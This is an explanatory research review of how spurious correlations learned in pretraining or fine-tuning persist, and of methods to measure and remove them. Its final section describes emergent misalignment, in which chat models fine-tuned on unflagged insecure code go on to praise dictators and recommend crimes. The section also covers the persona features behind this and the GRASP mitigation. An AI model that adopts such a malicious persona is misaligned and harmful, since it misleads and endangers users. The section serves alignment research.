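The network that had seen squares in pretraining made more of these errors on a range of new tasks. The effect was largest when the researchers trained only a new output layer and smaller after full fine-tuning. They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with several other architectures, and under full fine-tuning all of them seemed to be less affected by the square than the ResNet-18.

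The linear argument only partly explains this result. A new task needs a new output layer, so there is no old output weight on the square for fine-tuning to preserve. The square must affect predictions through features that the new layer uses for other purposes. Putting the square on more dog pictures also made the pretrained network more sensitive to it but had no clear effect on the adapted network's sensitivity, whereas in the linear model a larger weight before fine-tuning would mean a larger weight afterwards.

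Salman and colleagues also tried adding the square to the new training data at random, equally often in every class. Full fine-tuning then removed the reliance, but training only the output layer did not remove all of it. Output-layer training can leave some reliance when one frozen feature mixes the two cues, as in Ye and colleagues' model, whereas full fine-tuning can change the feature itself. If the frozen feature is $0.5c + 0.5s$ and $s$ is now unrelated to the label, the best output weight is 1, and the spurious cue still has as much influence as the core one.

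### Natural cues are harder to remove

Natural spurious cues survived fine-tuning in more of Salman and colleagues' experiments than an artificial yellow square did. Natural cues often overlap with useful features, while the square has little in common with anything else in a photograph.

In one experiment, researchers pretrained a network to tell dogs from cats on pictures where people accompanied the dogs but never the cats. They then fine-tuned it on 970 pictures without people. Afterwards the network was still highly sensitive to the presence of people, whether or not the researchers had frozen the features. In principle, weight decay could erase a cue that is absent from the fine-tuning data, because it shrinks all the weights. It was far too weak here, since halving a weight would have taken over 250,000 steps at the settings used and fine-tuning lasted about 100 steps.

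Another experiment used CelebA faces, and the task was to tell old faces from young ones. The pretraining set had 4,000 old men and 4,000 young women, but only 1,000 old women and 1,000 young men. The fine-tuning set had 2,500 faces from each of the four groups, so gender no longer predicted age. The network still relied on gender more than one with balanced pretraining did, both after full fine-tuning and with frozen features.

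This conflicts with the second row of the earlier table, where an uninformative cue disappears quickly. One possible reason is that the visual signs of age and gender overlap, so the network can't drop one without losing part of the other. Another is that training was too short, at about 200 steps. The network may also have learned to classify its training faces correctly before it dropped the cue, which would leave little error to drive further change. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

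The researchers also looked for biases that ImageNet already contains. A network trained on it tends to predict "tennis ball" when a picture has a round yellow shape and "chain-link fence" when it has a wire pattern. They fine-tuned such a network on CIFAR-10, which has neither class, and overlaid these patterns on the test pictures. Its predictions shifted heavily towards particular classes, while those of networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 stayed almost evenly spread. This shows that pretraining made the network sensitive to the patterns, but the control is weaker than in the experiments with planted biases, because the networks differ in everything learned from ImageNet, not just one correlation.

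### Can better fine-tuning data override the bias?

Wang and Russakovsky are more optimistic about full fine-tuning. In their experiments, enough fine-tuning data removed the bias inherited from pretraining on gender. The amount needed depended on the attribute, with earrings requiring about 512 pictures and bags under the eyes about 4,096.

They used a regression to test what made inherited bias more likely. Its 22 observations covered 11 attributes, each tested once with its natural correlation with gender and once with data selected so that 80% of the people with the attribute were women. Pretraining on gender mattered more when gender predicted the attribute well in the fine-tuning data, and when gender was easier for a network to learn than the attribute. The first finding matches the linear example, where a cue that is right 95% of the time loses weight ten times more slowly than an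 uninformative one. The estimates are imprecise, since the 95% interval for the effect of correlation runs from 0.53 to 3.85.

They then changed the correlation in their eye-bag task by varying the proportion of women among the positive examples used for fine-tuning. Each time, they fine-tuned a MoCo-pretrained network on 1,024 pictures. The test set kept the original proportion, in which women made up 20% of the people with eye bags. The gap is the false-positive rate for women minus that for men. AUC measures how well the network ranks positives above negatives, and 1 is perfect.

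| Women among fine-tuning pictures with eye bags | AUC | Gap in false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 |

Moving from 20% to 30% cut the gap by about two fifths without lowering AUC. When the researchers reweighted their existing images instead of adding new ones, the same change reduced the gap from −0.45 to −0.34, and moving to 40% reduced it to −0.17. Reweighting works less well, presumably because the network learns less from a few repeated examples than from new ones.

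These results don't show how much of the gap was inherited from pretraining. The fine-tuning data also linked eye bags to men, so a network without any bias from pretraining could have learned the connection from that data alone. The experiment shows that changing the fine-tuning data can reduce the total bias, which is useful in practice, but it doesn't show that this overwrites what pretraining taught.

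Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze layers. The yellow square result fits this explanation, since random placement removed the reliance on the square only under full fine-tuning. But the reliance on people and on gender survived full fine-tuning, so freezing can't be the whole explanation. The choice of network may also have contributed, since Salman and colleagues' main experiments used a ResNet-18, the architecture that retained the most reliance on the square, while Wang and Russakovsky used a ResNet-50.

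### Pretraining can remove one cue and add another

Experiments with a planted cue can only find the bias that the researchers put there. *MODELDIFF* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of training on the same dataset without requiring researchers to choose a cue in advance. For each way, it trains many networks on random subsets of the data to estimate how much every training example affects every test prediction. It then finds groups of test pictures for which networks trained in the two ways depend on different training examples. The researchers look for a visible pattern in each group and add that pattern to other pictures to check whether it changes the predictions.

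They applied this to Waterbirds, comparing networks trained from scratch with networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. The table gives the average change in the networks' confidence that the picture shows a landbird.

| Change to the picture | Trained from scratch | Pretrained, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Add a yellow patch | +12% | −4% |
| Add a human face to the background | −1% | +4% |

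Pretraining largely removed the reliance on yellow but made the networks respond to faces. An average robustness score could hide both effects.

The response to faces may not be an inherited bias in the same sense as the response to yellow squares. ImageNet contains many people, so pretraining probably produced features that respond to faces, but it wouldn't have linked faces to landbirds rather than waterbirds. The network must have learned that link during fine-tuning. If faces appear more often in the land backgrounds, then the fine-tuning data made predictive a cue that pretraining had made easy to detect. The cue would then be newly acquired, although a network without pretraining might not have acquired it. The comparison is also with training from scratch, so it measures what pretraining changed, not whether fine-tuning increased an existing reliance.

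### Does the old feature remain inside the network?

A network may stop using a cue but keep the feature that detects it. In the two-weight model from earlier, feature $i$ has a first-layer weight $w_i$ and an output weight $a_i$. If fine-tuning reduces $a_i$ to zero but leaves $w_i$ at 2, the network no longer relies on the cue. But $a_i$ grows at a rate proportional to $w_i$, so if later data make the cue useful again, $a_i$ initially grows 20 times faster than it would if $w_i$ were 0.1.

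In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues studied small models on artificial tasks, where they could examine which abilities were present inside the network. Fine-tuning often made an ability seem to disappear, but in most cases it had only added a small change, which they call a wrapper, on top of the original computation. Further training on a task that needed the ability brought it back within a few steps. If spurious features behave the same way, a bias that seems to have gone could return after another round of fine-tuning. But a model that can still detect a spurious feature internally relies on it only if that detection affects the output.

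*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) looks in the weights for evidence that a spurious feature has persisted. It averages the weights of two trained networks in varying proportions and measures the loss at each mixture. The paper argues that if the loss rises sharply between the two networks, forming a barrier, they use different mechanisms, meaning that their predictions respond to different changes in the input. Ordinary fine-tuning can fail to produce a barrier and can also fail to remove reliance on a spurious cue. The paper proposes connectivity-based fine-tuning, which moves the network to weights separated from its original weights by a barrier. This method reduced reliance on the spurious cue on several synthetic datasets.

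A loss barrier suggests that the mechanism has changed, but the mechanism can also change without one. For example, a linear model with squared error never has a barrier, because its loss is convex, even when fine-tuning reduces the spurious weight from 0.5 to 0.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi's X-ray study, described in the first section, covers a single attention head. After full fine-tuning, the share of images in which the head fixated on corner text rose from 61.5% to 62.5%, or from 123 images to 125. Such a small rise isn't evidence of amplification. If the same 200 images were tested before and after, the strongest case for an increase would be that two images gained the fixation and none lost it. Two changes would go in the same direction half the time by chance.

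The figures suggest that the model's fixation on the corner text persisted after fine-tuning, but they don't show that its diagnosis depended on that text. To show that reliance persisted, the researchers would have to remove the text from the images and measure how much the output changes, both for the fine-tuned model and for a linear probe on the pretrained features as the baseline.

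## How does robustness change during fine-tuning on real data?

Most of the experiments so far tested a network only before and after fine-tuning. Testing it during fine-tuning as well shows when it gains or loses robustness, which helps distinguish between the theories. For example, if feature distortion causes the loss, full fine-tuning should reduce robustness but training only the output layer should not.

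### Effective robustness

OOD accuracy usually rises along with ID accuracy, so researchers need a way to tell whether a network is unusually robust or just better at the task. Across many image classifiers, the two accuracies lie close to a straight line after the transformation $\text{logit}(a) = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$. The effective robustness of a classifier $f$ is the amount by which its OOD accuracy exceeds the value $\beta$ that this line predicts from its ID accuracy:

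$$\rho(f) = \text{Acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{Acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big).$$

For CIFAR-10 and its close replica CIFAR-10.1, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted the line

$$\text{logit}\,\beta(a) = 0.8318\,\text{logit}(a) - 0.4736.$$

The line predicts that a network with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 will get 79.5% on CIFAR-10.1. If the network gets 83%, its effective robustness is 3.5 points. Suppose further training raises the two accuracies to 95% and 88%. The line now predicts 87.8%, so effective robustness has fallen to 0.2 points even though OOD accuracy has risen by 5 points.

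A loss of effective robustness therefore means that a network has become more like ordinary networks with the same ID accuracy, but it doesn't show which cues the network uses. If all the networks on the line rely on backgrounds, a network with an effective robustness of zero may rely on them just as much.

### Robustness that appears and then vanishes

Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness after every epoch (one pass through the training data). They fine-tuned six ImageNet-pretrained networks, including AlexNet and several ResNets, on CIFAR-10. They also adapted larger ResNets, called Big Transfer (BiT) models, to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The largest dataset used to pretrain the BiT models was JFT, an internal Google collection of 300 million images.

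The pretrained networks' effective robustness rose during fine-tuning, peaked and then gradually declined, while networks that started from random weights never had a significant amount. By the end of training, effective robustness had vanished on ImageNetV2, a close replica of ImageNet. The same network still had some on ImageNet-R, which includes paintings and sculptures, and on ObjectNet, another collection of object photographs.

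The peak was generally higher when the pretraining data were larger and more diverse. With random subsets of JFT, it rose until the subset reached about 32 million images and then levelled off, perhaps because the number of pretraining steps was fixed. Diversity seemed to matter separately from the amount of data. Training on the smaller standard ImageNet after ImageNet-21k lowered the peak on CIFAR-10.1 by about 1 point. Fine-tuning on the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images gave a higher peak but lower ID accuracy than fine-tuning on 5,000 random ones.

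Feature distortion can't explain the loss on ImageNetV2, because the researchers trained only the output layer of the pretrained BiT models, so their features didn't change. On CIFAR-10, training the whole network and training only the output layer produced about the same effective robustness in each of the other six networks. Similarly, CLIP had high effective robustness when used zero-shot (matching images to class names without any fine-tuning), but a logistic regression on its frozen features had almost none.

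These results suggest that the output layer gradually puts weight on features that help only on the fine-tuning dataset, as in the earlier account of linear probes. But the study measured only OOD accuracy and didn't test any particular cue. At its peak, one JFT-pretrained network correctly classified 237 ImageNet images that every standard network got wrong, and the researchers couldn't see any pattern in them.

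They also tested whether networks lose effective robustness because they forget the pretraining task. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet dropped from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63% but didn't preserve any additional effective robustness.

A later study supports the finding about fully trained networks. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) evaluated 55 pretrained models that others had fine-tuned on ImageNet. None had an effective robustness above 1.8 points on ImageNetV2, even though the largest had a billion parameters and was pretrained on 2 billion image-text pairs. The study didn't test whether newer networks are also more robust earlier in fine-tuning. The 2025 comparison by Li and colleagues doesn't show this either, because it reports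 only peak OOD accuracy.

### Failure to extrapolate and bias in the data

Cohen-Wang and colleagues argue that pretraining helps a network extrapolate to inputs unlike its fine-tuning data, but doesn't correct biases within those data. This could explain why effective robustness would survive on ImageNet-R but not on ImageNetV2. More waterbirds on land would be an in-support shift, because the Waterbirds training set already contains every combination of bird and background. Photographs taken at night would contain something new, so they would be an out-of-support shift.

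Their theoretical argument uses logistic regression. Suppose the fine-tuning inputs span only a subspace $W$ of the input space. Theorem 4.1 shows that gradient descent from pretrained weights $w_0$, with a suitable learning rate, converges to

$$\hat{w} = w^* + P_{\perp} w_0,$$

where $w^*$ depends only on the fine-tuning data and $P_{\perp} w_0$ is the part of the pretrained weights perpendicular to $W$. As in Kumar and colleagues' theorem, training can't change that part. Pretraining therefore has no effect on the final predictions for inputs inside $W$. The theorem assumes that the loss has a minimum, which excludes data that a linear rule can classify perfectly. Fine-tuned networks often do fit their training data perfectly, so the theorem is only a rough guide to how they behave.

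Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea by adding a colour cue to ImageNet. They tinted every training picture, half with a colour specific to its class and half with a random colour, and tinted all the test pictures with random colours. They fine-tuned two pretrained vision transformers and compared them with the same architecture trained from scratch. The pretrained models had almost no effective robustness to this change, whether trained with full fine-tuning, LP-FT or full fine-tuning from a zero-shot classifier. They had a substantial advantage when only the test pictures were tinted, or when the test pictures were upside down.

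This experiment does concern a named cue, but an effective robustness of zero means only that a pretrained model did no better out of distribution than one trained from scratch with the same ID accuracy. In Trivedi and colleagues' planted-digit experiment, the pretrained network relied less on the digit than the one trained from scratch. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the planted-digit experiment also switched to photographs from a different collection at test time and didn't match the networks on ID accuracy, so pretraining could have helped with extrapolation.

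The tint experiment also produced something like the pattern that Andreassen and colleagues had found. CLIP kept substantial effective robustness to the spurious tint when it was fine-tuned from its zero-shot classifier with a low learning rate or for few epochs. But these runs were usually less accurate both in and out of distribution, and the settings with the best in-distribution accuracy left little effective robustness. The evidence comes from separate runs with different settings, not from one network over time.

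For natural shifts, the researchers trained a classifier to tell ImageNet pictures from those in each OOD test set, and used it to find the OOD pictures that could plausibly have come from ImageNet. On ImageNet-R and a set of sketches, pretrained models had much higher effective robustness on the remaining pictures than on the plausible ones. The difference shrank but remained after the researchers adjusted for how hard the pictures were. The plausible groups were small (588 pictures from ImageNet-R and 162 sketches). ImageNetV2 looks so much like ImageNet that extrapolation probably isn't the main problem there, which would explain why pretraining gives so little lasting benefit there. These tests again measure only OOD accuracy.

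If pretraining already enables a model to extrapolate, a small unbiased fine-tuning set might be enough. Cohen-Wang and colleagues built one for the CelebA hair-colour task from 32 pictures of women and 32 copies edited to change only the hair colour. CLIP fine-tuned on these 64 pictures was accurate and had high effective robustness, measured by worst-group accuracy. CLIP fine-tuned on the full CelebA training set, where gender predicts hair colour, had very little effective robustness. Fine-tuning on 64 unedited, class-balanced pictures of women also worked well.

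This success depends on how much the pretrained model already relies on gender, because Theorem 4.1 implies that fine-tuning on women alone would leave any such reliance in place. CLIP generalised well to men, but a model with a stronger inherited bias might not.

### Learning from counterexamples

Pretraining may still help with biased data if the counterexamples are rare, because a network must then generalise from very few of them. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) studied this in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, with word overlap as the spurious cue.

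In MultiNLI, a sentence that shares most of its words with another usually follows from it. The HANS test set contains pairs for which this rule fails. For example, "The manager saw the tourists" doesn't follow from "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists". A similar test for Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where the task is to recognise paraphrases, uses PAWS, which contains pairs with nearly the same words but different meanings.

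The table compares randomly initialized BERT, pretrained BERT, and RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was pretrained on ten times as much text.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, from scratch | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base, pretrained | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large, pretrained | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
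| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Pretraining helped a lot on HANS but hardly at all on PAWS. To find out why, Tu and colleagues removed counterexamples from the fine-tuning data. They ranked the MultiNLI pairs in which the second sentence doesn't follow from the first by how many words the sentences share, and removed those with the most overlap first. Once they had removed 6.4%, most of the pretrained models were close to chance (about 50%) on HANS, like the model trained from scratch. Removing the same number of random examples had no such effect. RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the others.

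Tu and colleagues conclude that pretrained models generalise from a small number of counterexamples, but the number is small only relative to the size of the training set. In MultiNLI, 6.4% of the 393,000 training pairs is about 25,000, whereas there are only 727 counterexamples in which every word of the second sentence appears in the first. The models evidently also learned from pairs with less overlap.

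An experiment on QQP shows that a much smaller number of examples can matter. Training BERT-base on QQP together with several related datasets raised its accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%. Removing 228 of QQP's 364,000 pairs, all of them non-paraphrases whose two sentences contain the same words, lowered accuracy to 38.2%. Removing 228 random pairs instead lowered it only to 44.3%. Most of the benefit of the extra datasets therefore depended on the 228 same-word pairs.

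PAWS was still much harder than HANS. All the models trained directly on about 12,000 examples of each quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. The PAWS sentences are longer and more complex, so a few hundred counterexamples probably don't teach a model enough about them.

Longer fine-tuning improved BERT-base's accuracy on HANS and PAWS until around the tenth epoch, although its accuracy on MultiNLI and QQP levelled off after about three. The training loss on high-overlap counterexamples took more than 15 epochs to get close to zero. This fits the weak form of simplicity bias. The evidence concerns a named cue, overlap, but the researchers measured accuracy on examples where the cue misleads and didn't change the overlap within a pair.

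Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider these results consistent with their own. In the tint experiment, pretraining also helped somewhat when 90% of the training pictures had their class's colour, and the researchers suggest that pretrained models extrapolate better from the few counterexamples. It's less clear why Tu and colleagues' models lost nearly all of their advantage when there were no counterexamples, since the shift would then be out of support, where pretraining is supposed to help.

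One possible explanation is that pretraining helps with unseen combinations only if the starting model already favours the core feature. BERT had a randomly initialised output layer, so it had no initial tendency to answer correctly, whereas CLIP's zero-shot classifier started with useful weights. None of these experiments varied both the starting classifier and the number of counterexamples.

### When longer training hurts the minority

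Longer fine-tuning can also reduce robustness. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) found that worst-group accuracy can collapse during training with common class-balancing methods. The study covers named cues, such as gender in CelebA and mentions of identity groups in CivilComments, but measures reliance on them only through group accuracy.

CelebA has 5.7 times as many non-blond people as blond ones. Upsampling balances the classes by drawing blond examples more often, upweighting by giving them more weight in the loss, and subsetting by discarding non-blond examples at random until the classes are the same size. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned a ConvNeXt-V2 image network and BERT until the training loss was close to zero. With upsampling and upweighting, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments eventually collapsed to no better than it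 was without balancing. Stopping training early, at the right time, seemed to prevent this.

Subsetting did better than upsampling on CelebA even though the correlation in the training examples is, on average, equally strong under both methods. The training set has 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. Both methods make blond men about 2.9% of the examples the network trains on, and the proportions of the other groups also match on average. But with upsampling, the network trains on each blond man 5.7 times as often as on each non-blond person. LaBonte and colleagues therefore believe that it overfits to the few blond men.

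That explanation fits memorisation better than feature distortion, although the researchers didn't test it by refitting the output layer. In Izmailov and colleagues' experiments, refitting restored much of the worst-group accuracy that group DRO networks had lost through long training. If the same is true here, the network still has the useful features, but its output layer uses them badly.

Subsetting has its own risk, because it can discard too many examples from a group that is already small. Only 184 of the 3,682 landbirds in Waterbirds appear on water. Cutting the landbirds to the number of waterbirds leaves about 56 of them, which lowers worst-group accuracy. LaBonte and colleagues therefore combined the methods by discarding some of the larger class and then upsampling the smaller one. This gave the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (81.1%) and CivilComments (77.6%), while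 subsetting alone was best on CelebA (74.1%). Choosing the method by worst-class accuracy, which requires no group labels, led to the same choice as worst-group accuracy on all three datasets.

In Tu and colleagues' experiments, BERT kept improving on rare examples during long training, perhaps because it could learn a general rule from them. The researchers also didn't repeat the rare examples more often than the others. More training therefore seems to help a minority group only when the network can still learn something general from its examples, rather than just memorise them.

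### The effect of model size

Model size also affected robustness. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2 networks with 3.4 to 88 million parameters and BERT models with 4 to 109 million. With a suitable balancing method, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy. The improvement was up to 12 points for models that could fit every training example and up to 40 for those that couldn't. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as size increased, most severely on CivilComments. Average accuracy on the training data rose with size in every case, so it didn't show when worst-group accuracy had stalled or fallen.

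The largest gains were on MultiNLI, which already has balanced classes and which none of the BERT models fitted perfectly. This agrees with the HANS results, where BERT-large beat BERT-base by 9 points. A larger model may generalise better from counterexamples as long as it hasn't memorised them. But on CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell slightly once models were large enough to fit all the training data, while on Waterbirds and CelebA it kept rising well past that point. LaBonte and colleagues don't know why the datasets differ. All of these models are tiny by current standards, so the trends may not continue in larger ones.

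## What happens when a language model is fine-tuned on data with an incidental property?

Most of the spurious features so far were parts of a classifier's input, such as a background or a shared word. A language model that writes text can also pick up a spurious property of its training answers. If every piece of financial advice in the fine-tuning data is sarcastic, training makes the model better at financial advice and more sarcastic. The data contain no counterexamples like those that helped BERT in the last section. If the sarcasm also appears in answers about cooking, the model has learned it as a general habit. Unlike with most classifiers, the original model can serve directly as the baseline for amplification, because it can already answer questions about cooking.

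### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered the best-known case in 2025. They fine-tuned chat models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that contained security holes the answers didn't mention. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, for example by praising dictators or recommending crimes. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

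A second language model measures misalignment by rating each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect is smaller in open models. The original experiment found a rate of 4.7% on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and a repeat in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) found 6.6%.

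Betley and colleagues also ran two controls, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. The broad misbehaviour did not arise when the answers contained secure code, or when the data presented the insecure code as educational, so the vulnerable code can't be the whole cause. Insecure code suggests a malicious author when it is given without a warning, but a teacher when it is given to a security class. In this report's terms, writing vulnerable code is the task, and the malicious persona (the kind of author the answers seem to come from) is the spurious property.

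### Why a narrow dataset can change every answer

In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues treat a language model as a mixture of personas. The probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_p P(y \mid x, p)\,P(p \mid x),$$

where $p$ ranges over personas. Before fine-tuning, the weights $P(p \mid x)$ depend on the prompt, so a child's question makes a teacher's voice likely. If every training answer comes from one persona, fine-tuning raises the weight of that persona. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that it does so for all prompts, including those unlike the training data.

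An example with two personas shows why the educational control matters. Suppose a single parameter $b$ sets the probability $\pi$ of the malicious persona on every prompt, with $b$ the log-odds. If the malicious persona is $R$ times as likely as the ordinary one to write a given training answer, the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to $b$ is

$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R + 1 - \pi} - \pi.$$

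This gradient is the probability that the malicious persona wrote the answer, minus that persona's prior probability. With $\pi = 0.01$ and $R = 50$, the gradient is 0.33, so training makes the malicious persona more likely everywhere. In the educational version, the ordinary persona is just as likely to write the code, so $R = 1$ and the gradient is zero. The model can then learn the code without changing persona.

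The example assumes that one parameter controls the persona on every prompt. Real models seem to have something similar. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that are each rarely active. They found several "misaligned persona" features, including a toxic persona feature that controlled emergent misalignment most strongly. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning four open models on misaligned data amplified features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and suppressed features related to safety and to being an assistant. Strengthening single features in aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

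Nadaf found such a structure before any misalignment training. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, and recorded how the model's activations differed. The resulting directions for four domains, including code and sports, overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random directions. Adding the shared directions to the original model's activations raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 45.4%.

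However, fine-tuning on text that contains a villainous persona doesn't always cause emergent misalignment. Vetter and colleagues traced the features that cause misalignment to web documents about villains and domination, but fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably produce emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. One possible reason is that villainous answers teach the model to reply as a villain rather than just describe one, as a story would.

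### Finding the spurious direction in the weight update

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues then ask whether one can find the spurious property without knowing what it is. Their theory concerns fine-tuning with LoRA. For each adapted weight matrix, they treat the total update $\Delta W$ as proportional to the sum of the gradients from $N$ training examples, and they split each gradient into a spurious part and a task part:

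$$g_i = g_i^S + g_i^T.$$

They make three assumptions about these parts.

The spurious property is coherent, meaning that its gradient always has the same form, $g_i^S = \alpha_i\, u_S v_S^\top$. Only the positive size $\alpha_i$ varies, with average $\bar\alpha_S$. The matrix $u_S v_S^\top$ takes the component of the layer's input along $v_S$ and produces an output along $u_S$.

**The task is complex.** Its gradient is an average $\mu_T$ plus independent noise of size at most $\tau$. The average is spread about evenly over $r_T$ directions, as one might expect if insecure code includes many unrelated kinds of vulnerability, so no single direction has a size above $\|\mu_T\|_F/\sqrt{r_T}$, where $\|\mu_T\|_F$ is the total size of the average.

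**The spurious property is surprising.** The pretrained model assigns low probability to the property appearing with the task, so the property's gradient is much larger than the task's: $\bar\alpha_S \gg \|\mu_T\|_F$ and $\bar\alpha_S \gg \tau/\sqrt{N}$.

Any matrix can be written as a sum of pieces like $u v^\top$, each with a size called its singular value. Let $u_1$ and $v_1$ be the directions of the largest piece of $\Delta W$. Their overlap with the true spurious directions is $\omega = |u_1 \cdot u_S|\,|v_1 \cdot v_S|$, which equals 1 when the recovery is perfect. If $q = \|\mu_T\|_F/\bar\alpha_S$ is the size of the task gradient relative to the spurious one, Theorem 1 gives

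$$\omega \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{2q}{\sqrt{r_T}} - e_N,$$

where $e_N$ is an error from the noise that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. The proof compares two estimates of the largest singular value. It must be at least as large as the update's size along the true spurious directions, which is about $N\bar\alpha_S$ minus whatever the task and the noise can cancel. It also can't exceed the spurious part's size along $u_1$ and $v_1$ plus whatever the task and noise can add. Both can hold only if $u_1$ and $v_1$ lie close to $u_S$ and $v_S$.

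With unlimited data and a task spread over 25 directions, the bound is 0.92 if the spurious gradient is five times as large as the task gradient, and 0.6 if they are equal. If the task gradient is three times as large as the spurious gradient, the bound is negative, so it gives no guarantee. The spurious gradient therefore only has to be larger than the task gradient's component in any single direction, and the paper's more general theorem uses this weaker assumption.

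The calculation finds the largest consistent direction, whether or not it is spurious. If the task is simple and the persona is weak, this will be a task direction, so Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the directions before removing them. The theory also adds up gradients as if the weights stayed fixed, much as in the lazy regime described earlier, but real gradients change during training.

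### Training again without that direction

Their method, GRASP, uses the theorem in three stages. It fine-tunes the model normally with LoRA and records $u_1$ and $v_1$ for every adapted matrix. It then discards that model and starts again from the pretrained one. In the second run, it subtracts the recorded direction from each gradient $g$ before the update:

$$g \leftarrow g - (u_1^\top g\, v_1)\,u_1 v_1^\top.$$

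GRASP keeps $u_1^\top W v_1$ close to its pretrained value. It leaves the feature in place and is meant to stop fine-tuning from adding to it, so it wouldn't remove a bias the pretrained model already had. Other methods delete the feature from the model's activations, which can remove information the task needs. By Theorem 2, under the same assumptions, the projection removes nearly all of the spurious gradient and at most a fraction of order $1/\sqrt{r_T}$ of the task gradient.

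Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested GRASP on three datasets: insecure code, 7,049 conversations containing bad medical advice, and 3,407 Reddit documents about finance, of which 70% leaned right and the rest were neutral. They used the 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model for the insecure code and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen chat model for the other two datasets.

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary LoRA | GRASP |
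|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers to general questions | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Insecure code | Vulnerable code on the training task | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers to general questions | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Bad medical advice | Match to the training style (0 to 5) | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Reddit finance | Rightward drift on other political topics | 0.137 | 0.061 |
| Reddit finance | Financial substance (0 to 5) | 0.77 | 0.99 |

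The insecure-code result is the most convincing because the misalignment disappeared while the model still learned the task. A version of GRASP that found the direction from labelled examples had a misalignment rate of 0.6% after one pass through the data and 3.3% after two, whereas GRASP itself stayed at zero after two and three passes.

The medical result is based on only about 22 answers (2.7% of 800). In the Reddit experiment, GRASP scored higher on financial substance than ordinary fine-tuning but well below the original model's 1.69, so both kinds of fine-tuning weakened the skill they were meant to teach. The judge scored right-leaning answers 1, left-leaning answers 0, and neutral or mixed answers 0.5. If the reported lean is the average of these scores, its rise from 0.34 to 0.47 under ordinary fine-tuning could partly come from left-leaning answers becoming neutral.

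The weight updates had one dominant direction, which accounted for 60% of the update's variance in the medical experiment and 63% in the Reddit experiment. But the researchers don't report the same measurement for a dataset without a spurious property, so we can't tell whether a dominant direction is a sign of such a property.

Nadaf found that a similar projection had no effect. When he blocked weight updates along the persona directions taken from the original model's activations, the misalignment rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the block. Removing those directions from the activations during training prevented misalignment, but it also stopped the model from learning the harmful advice it was being trained to give.

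The difference probably arises because GRASP takes its directions from a completed weight update. Nadaf's activation directions overlapped with the relevant weight directions only about as much as expected by chance. When he instead blocked directions from completed updates, a measure based on answer probabilities improved 3.6 times as much as with random directions. But the judged misalignment rate fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, far less than in the GRASP experiments.

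### Do surprising properties produce larger gradients?

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues justify their third assumption by arguing that a pretrained model assigns a low probability to a malicious persona in ordinary coding help. They add that safety training lowers this probability further. Unlikely training targets have a high loss, so they should produce large gradients. The model can already write code, so the gradients from the coding task should be moderate.

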